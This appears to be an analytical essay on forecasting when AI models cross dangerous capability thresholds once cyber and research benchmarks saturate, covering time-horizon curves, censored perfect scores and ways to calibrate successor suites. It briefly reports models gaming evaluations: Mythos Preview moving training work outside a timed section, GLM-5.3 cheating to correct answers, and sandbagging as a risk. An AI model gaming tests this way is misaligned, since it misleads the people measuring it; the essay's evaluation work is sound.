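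How much a forecaster loses depends on how fast models improved during the blind interval. Over nine months, a doubling time of eight months implies 2.2-fold growth, and a doubling time of four months implies 4.8-fold growth. The table applies these growth factors to the estimate for Opus 4.6 and to the ends of that estimate's interval.

| Time horizon in February | After nine months, doubling every 8 months | After nine months, doubling every 4 months |
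|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 12 hours | 25 hours |
| 12 hours | 26 hours | 57 hours |
| 66 hours | 144 hours | 314 hours |

If the threshold were a working month of 167 hours, the middle row would put it 21 months away at the slower pace and six at the faster one. Combining the extremes overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because all the errors would have to point the same way. But even with the middle row alone, a developer would not know whether it had six months or 21 to prepare safeguards.

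### How curve choice moves estimates at the edge

Near the end of a suite, the estimate depends increasingly on the analyst's assumptions. METR models the chance that an AI model completes a task as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the two horizons are far apart when the curve is shallow. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. A curve that shallow still predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, and the suite has no tasks longer than that to test the curve against.

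METR refitted the data for Opus 4.6 with several other reasonable curves. The 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% time horizon by a factor of about 2. At a four-month doubling time, the first is equivalent to more than two months of progress and the second to about four months. The choice of curve usually mattered less for other models, which were further from the edge of the task suite's range.

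The curve that best predicted results on held-out task families gives every model the same slope. It put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. With so few long tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. A forecaster could reasonably use the shared slope by default near saturation and publish the range from the other curves beside it.

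Errors in the task lengths also matter most here. Many of the tasks that appear longest probably have overestimated times, just as many of the top scorers on a noisy exam were lucky. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% time horizons fell by 10–15%. A rougher correction, based on simulating extra noise and extrapolating from its effect back to noiseless data, suggested a reduction of 25–40% for Opus 4.6, but this estimate is very uncertain.

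Some corrections raise the result. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some experts never finish is harder than the successful times suggest. At a four-month doubling time, a 40% reduction and a 47% increase differ by about five months of progress. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these analysis choices, which is a reason to work on new long tasks before refining the curve.

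### AISI's capped cyber series

The best-known time-horizon series for hacking reached the same limit in the spring of 2026. AISI reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result didn't depend on a single release.

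Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it could not settle the question with its suite. The suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

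Six tasks are too few to support even the figure AISI wants to report. If we count each task once, six successes out of six show with 95% confidence only that a model can solve at least 61% of such tasks. Showing a success rate of at least 80% would take 14 successes out of 14. AISI also has few human completion times for the six tasks, so the tasks' place on the scale is uncertain.

AISI kept the series going this long by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task and giving them simple agent software. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate time horizons. The limit makes old tasks hard again, so no one has to write new ones. It also keeps results comparable, provided that every model in the trend ran under it.

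With the budget capped, the trend measures models below their full ability. Since newer models gain more from large budgets, the capped series probably understates how fast real ability is growing, and a threshold based on what an attacker could achieve still needs the separate high-budget runs described earlier. The cap also leaves little headroom now, since Mythos Preview solved the long tasks despite it. A tighter cap would restore some headroom, but AISI would have to rerun the older models under it.

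### Using a perfect score in a trend

A perfect score still gives a lower bound on ability. If a model solves each task with probability P, its chance of solving 40 independent tasks out of 40 is P^40, which falls to 5% when P is 0.928. Forty successes therefore put its success rate above 92.8% with 95% confidence. When a = 1, its ability is at least 2.6 units above the items. For n successes, the bound is approximately:

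ability − difficulty ≥ ln(n / 3) / a

The bound rises only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so keeping pace with models that gain 1.2 units a year by adding tasks of the same kind would mean multiplying the number of tasks by 3.3 every year. The bound also holds only if successes reflect ability, and a leaked solution or a trick that fools the grader can produce a perfect score without it.

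Forecasters often omit perfect scores from the chart or plot them as ordinary points, and both choices bias the trend. For example, five models might be released at six-month intervals, with the first three solving 20, 26 and 31 of 40 tasks and the last two solving all 40.

| Treatment of the two perfect scores | Pace, in units a year | Ability at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.2 | 2.5 |
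| Plot both as points at 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Enter both as lower bounds | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Leaving out the perfect scores discards the main evidence that progress has sped up. On the trend of the first three models, the fourth would have had an ability of 1.9 and about a 0.3% chance of a perfect score. Plotting perfect scores as points shows faster progress at first, but it places every later model with a perfect score at 2.6 as well. A sixth model would bring the pace back down to 1.2 units a year and more would lower it further, so the chart would show a slowdown caused entirely by the ceiling.

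To treat a perfect score as a lower bound on ability, the analyst chooses the trend line that makes all five results together most probable. The probability of a perfect score is P^40, which is 0.6% for a model with an ability of 2, 14% at 3 and 48% at 4. A perfect score therefore counts against lines that are too low at that date, but not against lines that are far higher. Statisticians call such results censored, and treat patients who are still alive at the end of a medical trial the same way.

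The figure of 2.1 units a year still depends on the trend being straight. Only the first three scores limit how steep the line can be, and if the pace changed after month 12, the two perfect scores are compatible with any faster rate. A forecast made during a blind interval should therefore give a firm lower bound on ability and no upper bound. For METR's Mythos Preview result, the equivalent is to enter the whole interval from 8.5 hours upwards instead of a single point at 16 hours.

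### Substitute signals

Several other measurements continue to change after the success rate stops. One of the most convenient is the number of tokens a model uses per success, because testers can record it on the old suite. It can separate models that success rates can't, since only AISI's token limit distinguished GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview on the six long tasks. Tokens are a better measure than dollars because a developer can cut its prices without changing the model. But a model may use fewer tokens without becoming able to do anything harder, so a fall in tokens per success is weak evidence of how close the model is to a threshold.

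Reliability over repeated attempts is closer to what a threshold describes, because an attacker would want a tool that works every time. But it can track improvement only over a limited range. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed tasks can show reliability improving without a complete switch from failure to success, and they disappear as a suite saturates.

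A high success rate can also depend on only a few underlying problems. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a test from 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts at each, and Mythos Preview succeeded far more often than earlier models. Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so its 250 attempts were much less informative than 250 separate problems would have been. Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did best.

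Tests with no maximum score avoid the ceiling. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, models speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 17-fold for Opus 4.5 to 34-fold for Opus 4.6 and 52-fold for Mythos Preview. But these scores can also depend on the agent software. On a second task, Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speed-up with standard software and 427-fold with experimental software, more than Mythos Preview's 399-fold. In the training task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the work outside the timed section, and Anthropic had to exclude those runs.

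A general capability index draws on more data than any of these, but inferring a specific ability from it is risky. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

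The gap may be smaller for a cyber threshold than for messy office work, because a test can usually check automatically whether a hack succeeded. Naam's comparison is still a strong argument against reading a capability level off an index. The index remains useful for spotting a change of pace, if its own benchmarks have not saturated too.

Staff surveys are quick and cover abilities that no test measures. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said yes, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the surrounding software. One yes out of 18 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to 27%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would have fallen after discussion with respondents, as they had for the previous model. A survey whose results change this much after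 discussion can't show when a model crossed a threshold, although repeating the same questions to the same people would make it more useful.

The public gives the most weight to incidents and official warnings, which usually arrive last. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared in December, at about the same time as AISI's Zero Energy results. The warning shouldn't count as independent confirmation, since NCSC had advised on AISI's harder ranges. The number of reported incidents also depends on who has access to a model and how well defenders detect attacks, so a month with few reports is poor evidence that ability is low.

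### Deciding without a usable trend

Some forecasters think that signals like these are enough to work with. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates within days. They forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a similar conclusion and stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds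 better AI.)

Their case is strong, because a forecaster who waits for a calibrated successor still makes an implicit forecast, usually that the old trend continued, and by November that was a poor guess. But the estimate is too wide to replace a measurement. Nine months contain about 12 months' worth of progress at 1.3 times the old pace, and 27 at three times. That range is enough to conclude that a threshold has probably moved closer, but not that a particular model is still below it.

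Deciding on safeguards is a different problem because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A safeguard that arrives six months early wastes money and may block useful work, while one that arrives six months late may fail to prevent an attack. This is why a threshold is treated as possibly crossed whenever the evidence can't rule it out, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

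Anthropic has followed both approaches, even within the system card for Mythos Preview. One of its thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crossed this threshold, and applied filters that block dangerous requests in real time anyway. It explains that when the safeguards are already in place, the exact answer matters less to the overall risk assessment.

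Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold for automated AI research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model had beaten the top human performance thresholds on the research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule the danger out. Anthropic relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, informed by employees' daily use of the model. It admitted that outsiders would find this judgement hard to check, and called users' reports "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". The two decisions may differ partly because filters for weapons requests already existed, while there is no equally simple filter for faster research.

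If developers treated every saturated suite as a crossed threshold, they would impose their strongest safeguards long before they needed them, because rule-out tests saturate early by design. Failures on harder tasks can show that a model is still below the threshold. If a model fails all 40 tasks in an uncalibrated successor, its success rate on such tasks is below 7.2% with 95% confidence. That result can't extend a trend on the old scale, but if the tasks themselves represent the threshold, developers can use it without linking the two suites.

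Failures on a harder suite can therefore justify waiting, but only for the model that failed, and only if testers used generous budgets and the model was not sandbagging. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A developer that planned Astra's safeguards around Sol's failures would have had no warning from the range itself.

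## Calibrating the successor before the old suite is exhausted

Testers can shorten the blind interval by running the successor while the old suite still separates the best models. They can combine four methods.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early overlap | New tasks, private anchors, current models | A link based on mid-range scores | Models may improve faster than testers can build |
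| Fixed panel | Saved open-weight models and agent software | A check on whether the scale has moved | The panel may be too weak to solve anything |
| Reduced budgets | One strong model, several token limits | Mid-range scores on the successor | A short budget doesn't imitate low skill |
| Difficulty without strong models | Expert times or task descriptions | Provisional difficulties | Large errors, especially on unfamiliar suites |

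### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is a score on the old suite at which testers agree to start work on the successor. Suppose the trigger is 70%. If the tasks are equally difficult and a = 1, the best models must then gain 1.35 units to reach 90%, where they stop being useful as common models. That takes 13 or 14 months at 1.2 units a year, but less than seven months at twice that pace.

The score at which work on the successor has to start depends on how long it takes to build and run. The table shows the starting score needed for the successor to be ready when the best models reach 90%.

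| Pace of the best models | Ready in 6 months | Ready in 12 months | Ready in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 units a year | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 2.4 units a year | 73% | 45% | 20% |
| 6.6 units a year (Cybench, late 2025) | 25% | 1% | below 1% |

The pace of improvement can also change after testers have chosen the trigger. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that most models scored below 25% on Cybench through late 2024, but the top score had reached 82% by November 2025. Anyone who estimated the pace in 2024 would have expected scores to rise much more slowly. Claude Opus 4.5 would have set off a 70% trigger that November, and Opus 4.6 passed 90% less than three months later.

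Three months is too short to build a suite of this kind. Irregular spent about six months on its newest one, according to its *FrontierCyber*. Axios dates the release to late June 2026, more than two months after Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench. METR was late too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even its expanded suite "nearly saturated" and said that it needed longer tasks, but METR did not publish results with much longer ones until November.

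A trigger of about 50% would be safer, but testers would have to guess further ahead how hard the new tasks should be, and the finished tasks would have longer to leak.

### Private anchors and bridging items

When testers build the old suite, they can prepare to link it to a successor by writing extra tasks that they never publish. They run these private anchors with the old suite and later with the successor. To keep the tasks private, they also have to control who sees them during testing. For its private tasks, METR uses only hosting companies that agree not to retain any data, which limits where it can run open-weight models.

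Bridging items are tasks whose difficulty lies between the ranges of the two suites. If the successor is four units harder and a = 1, the usable overlap is only 0.4 units wide, as calculated earlier. A set of bridging items halfway between the two would overlap each suite by 2.4 units. Linking the suites through these items takes two steps, so if each step has an error of 0.2 units, the total error is about 0.28 units.

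One way to make bridging items is to vary how much a model is told. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) uses 40 real flaws for which companies paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Its tasks range from finding an unknown flaw without help to exploiting a specific flaw the model has been told about. Hints in between give intermediate difficulties without building a new system, but they also shift the skill being tested from finding flaws to exploiting them.

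Another way is to add defences to existing programs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. Its builders wrote 19 private programs and used 44 protective techniques to turn them into 262 versions. Adding defences keeps the skill being tested the same, but if a program leaks, its versions are likely to become easier together, so for estimating link error the suite is closer to 19 independent items than to 262.

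A successor can also include its own easier tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026), a suite about defending software, came with a Rasch scale fitted to four attempts by every agent at each of its 250 tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the three tiers of agents had predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42%, all well inside the useful range. The difficulty of 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) was above the strongest agent's ability, which leaves room for later models. The difficulties of tasks that no agent solved are still mostly guesswork, because the results show only that they are hard.

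### Irregular's three suites

Irregular's suites are a practical example of overlap. The oldest, Atomic Challenges, has short tasks with a single goal. CyScenarioBench has long attacks with many steps. FrontierCyber uses real phones, databases and other current products, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. The model succeeds if it reaches a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file.

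Early scores on the scenario tests were at the floor, so they can't link the two suites. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no model tested had solved any scenario test, although models had mostly saturated the older tasks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* likewise found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did well on the short tasks but completed nothing on CyScenarioBench.

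The next step went better because CyScenarioBench was still far from saturated when FrontierCyber appeared. The table combines results from two Irregular reports, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also includes scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
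| Atomic, network attacks | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The second report gives usable scores for two models on both CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber. If we treat the tasks in each suite as equally difficult and set a = 1, FrontierCyber is 0.7 units harder than CyScenarioBench according to Sol's scores and 0.9 units harder according to Astra's. These estimates agree well for such a crude calculation. But CyScenarioBench has only about ten scenarios, the two suites may count success differently, and we need a third model to check the line.

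FrontierCyber can also change over time as companies patch their products and previously unknown flaws become public. Irregular therefore dates each version of the suite, called a snapshot, and compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. Even a June run and a September run on one snapshot are not comparable, because attackers may have published new techniques in between.

Sol's score rose from 10% to 15%, which corresponds to about 0.5 units of ability, although it is nominally the same model. The set of challenges had changed, and the agent software may have changed too. When both models were tested on the same snapshot, Astra was 1.2 units ahead of Sol. A forecaster who compared Astra with Sol's earlier 10% would have put the gap at 1.7 units and, at 1.2 units a year, added about five months of false progress.

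### A panel of models that can always be rerun

A fixed panel is the standing set of open-weight models that Costa suggests. Testers save the models with the agent software and settings, and rerun them on every new suite or snapshot. For a suite like FrontierCyber, which is designed to change over time, a panel is the most direct way to build a continuous scale.

The panel has to score above zero on the successor, though. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when tested, but trailed the closed models by four to seven months. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench or FrontierCyber, although it often completed the early stages of an attack. Even the best panel available in summer 2026 could not have placed FrontierCyber on an older scale using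 full solutions alone, but credit for partial progress would have helped.

Irregular judged GLM-5.2's technical depth on short tasks comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and two other closed models, but all three did better than GLM-5.2 on CyScenarioBench. A link based on models like GLM-5.2 would therefore overstate how hard the longer suite is for Claude models. For this reason, a panel needs several model families, including some closed models for as long as their developers keep them available.

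Newer open-weight models can extend the panel to higher capability levels. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by October GLM-5.3 had succeeded at some multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. The model had also broken instructions in separate evaluations, so testers need to check how a panel model reached its answers before counting them. Testers should keep the old models when they add new ones, because the old models connect the scale to earlier suites.

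The panel may also need to be large. By Costa's figures, detecting a 10% error in the slope could take 23 to 31 common models, and large models are expensive to host (GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters). Testers can get more test-takers from a small panel by running each model with several kinds of agent software. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) obtained 497 agents from 216 models this way. But agents that share a model also share many of its weaknesses, so they add less evidence than the same number of separate models.

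### Strong models on short budgets

Sometimes no available model scores in the middle of the new scale, as happened on AISI's Zero Energy range. Running GPT-6 Astra on that range with fewer tokens might produce intermediate scores.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* suggests this can work. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Suppose a strong model solves 20% of a new suite at 10 million tokens and 60% at 100 million. If its score follows the same logarithmic pattern, it would solve about 32% at 20 million and 48% at 50 million, which gives four usable scores from one model.

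Testers may not need four sets of runs, because a run with a limit of 100 million tokens also shows whether the model had succeeded by 10, 20 or 50 million. This works only if the model isn't told its budget, since the budget could change how it plans its work.

The weakness is that a strong model with little time fails for different reasons than a weak model with plenty. The strong model runs out of tokens on long, routine tasks but may quickly solve a short task that needs an unusual idea. The weak model may grind through the routine work and never have the idea. This example shows how far apart their results could be:

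| Task | Weak model, full budget | Strong model, short budget |
|---|---|---|
| Short, needs an unusual technique | 10% | 60% |
| Long, mostly routine | 60% | 10% |

With a = 1, the short task is estimated to be 2.6 units harder than the long one from the weak model's results, but 2.6 units easier from the strong model's. If testers calibrated the successor on short-budget runs alone, they could get the order of the tasks backwards.

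They can check for this on the old suite, where they already have results from weaker models. If a strong model on a short budget finds the same tasks hard as the weaker models did, its short-budget runs are reasonable evidence on the successor too. If not, the runs are still useful for finding out how many tokens each task takes, but not for estimating difficulty. (AISI's token cap on its narrow suite has a different purpose, which is to keep an existing trend going.)

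### Human times and BRIDGE

Testers can also estimate a task's difficulty from the time experts need to complete it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted a two-parameter item response model to results from several suites at once, with 51% of the possible model-task results available. They then compared the fitted difficulties with human times for METR's original 170 tasks. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time and explained 81% of the variation in that logarithm. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

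Liu and colleagues use this line to estimate human times for suites that nobody has timed. They checked it on Cybench, where the first human team's time is known for each task. Of the tasks they kept, 92.3% had an estimate between half and double the real time, but the estimates explained only 45% of the variation. This could happen if most of those tasks took similar times, which would make the first result less impressive. BRIDGE's estimates were still better than language models' direct estimates, which were consistently too high.

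Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for such tasks are unreliable. The published test therefore provides no evidence about tasks beyond the models' range, which matter most during a blind interval. Once models start to succeed, testers can use BRIDGE instead of timing humans, but they can't use it to estimate how hard an unsolved task is.

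The successor might be calibrated by having experts time the new tasks and running the line backwards to convert their times to difficulties. Based on METR's figures for the spread of individual times, a single timing has a standard error of about one unit on BRIDGE's scale, or about seven months of progress at the six-month doubling time that Liu and colleagues estimate. That is a poor estimate for one anchor, but if experts time 40 tasks once each and their errors are independent, the standard error of the suite's average difficulty is only about 0.17 units, or just over a month.

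That figure depends on the line staying straight for tasks longer than any in the calibration, which BRIDGE does not test. If the line bends, all 40 difficulties will be wrong in the same direction. Human time may also mean something different on very long tasks. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

### Predicting difficulty from the task description

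The cheapest approach predicts a question's difficulty from its text, which requires neither strong models nor experts' time. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, trained such a predictor on questions from 22 datasets, using the results of 172 language models. The predicted difficulties fitted held-out results about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way. However, the datasets mostly contain short questions, and the main tests split the data at random rather than by difficulty. Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones would much more closely resemble the move from an old suite to its successor.

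Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. The average error on test requests was 0.15 units, but they measured it against their own predictor's estimate rather than how hard the questions proved to be. In a separate check, they gave new questions to real models. For eight models left out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities estimated from the originals. This supports using the questions to rank models, but doesn't show that each question had the requested difficulty.

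Difficulty predictions are much worse for agent tasks. Krsteski and Meyer tried to rank 5,230 tasks from 17 suites, including Cybench, by difficulty. Their predictor's features included the length of the task description and how uncertain small language models were when reading a reasoning trace about the task. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulties was 0.399 when the training data included tasks from the same suites, and 0.225 on a suite left out of training. In a related comparison on left-out suites, the predictor ordered a pair of tasks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

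Even a good score on this test would not solve the linking problem, because a link has to establish whether one suite is harder than another. Krsteski and Meyer rescaled difficulty within each suite, so their method predicts only whether a task is hard for its suite. *Messier* (2026) tried to predict difficulty without the rescaling and scored 0.484 to 0.508. Using the average difficulty of each task's suite as the prediction scored 0.465, but that average is unknown for a new suite.

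Some earlier results look better than they should because researchers measured them with AUC. This common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. Krsteski and Meyer show that a predictor giving every task the same difficulty still gets an AUC of 0.715, because it accounts for differences in ability between agents. They make this criticism of *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts results on coding tasks from features of the agent and the task.

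Still, these predictions are useful for sorting candidate tasks and finding broken ones. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting the difficulty of 100 tasks takes 25 times fewer tokens than running ten attempts at each. A task that proves much harder than predicted may be impossible as written. For example, agents succeeded only 9% of the time on one coding task of roughly average predicted difficulty, and an OpenAI audit had already found that its description left out necessary information.

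Expert judgement has similar limits. Before any model runs, Irregular sorts FrontierCyber's challenges into four bands using features such as the programming language, the defences and the likely number of steps. The table shows how two models did on the same snapshot, with the gain in ability calculated for a = 1.

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
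| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | no estimate |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did no better on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. Only the Elite results matched the predicted difficulty for both models. Irregular expects errors of this kind and adjusts the difficulties after seeing how models performed. Before that adjustment, the bands are a sensible way to spread tasks over a wide range, but they are too rough to use as difficulty estimates for linking the suites.

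### What long tasks cost

All of these methods need tasks that the best models can't yet solve, and such tasks take a long time to build. SRE-Bench took experts more than 5,000 hours, or about 260 hours for each of its 19 programs. The strongest of five models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, already scored 61.4% per program version, although it fully solved only 31.5% of the versions.

Timing the tasks adds many hours of expert work. If three experts each attempt 40 tasks that take 40 hours each, they need 4,800 hours in total, almost as many as it took to build all of SRE-Bench. Some experts will also give up on a task, which shows only that it takes longer than the time they spent.

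In April 2026, critics on an online forum argued that METR's shortage of long tasks was easy to fix. They said METR had the money and should add tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. METR's staff answered that they were working on it and that money was not the only obstacle. They had helped develop MirrorCode, a set of long coding tasks that Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* also discusses, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished. It was also less representative of METR's existing tasks than they had hoped.

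Another reply went further, arguing that the time horizon in its original form would eventually not be worth maintaining. It said that METR had already spent several researcher-years collecting an incomplete set of human times, and that building and timing tasks would probably get exponentially harder as the tasks got longer. The results would also become less meaningful, because most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained. The reply suggested cheaper replacements, such as AI judges of difficulty, but warned that many of them would not give results in human hours.

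One participant disagreed about how much work it takes to build a long task. He had contributed a task of about 20 hours to METR and spent less than 20 hours making it. Most of his effort went into meeting METR's required format and finding people to test the task. This is a single case, but it suggests that better tools for contributors could reduce the work of building long tasks, though they would not shorten the timing.

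A forecaster doesn't need human completion times if common models or anchors link the suites, since the threshold can stay on the old ability scale. Human times are then mainly a backup for the period before models start to succeed. For that purpose, timing many tasks once is better than timing a few several times. Thirty single attempts at 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 expert hours, a quarter of the full programme above, and would leave a random timing error of about 0.2 units in the average difficulty of those tasks.
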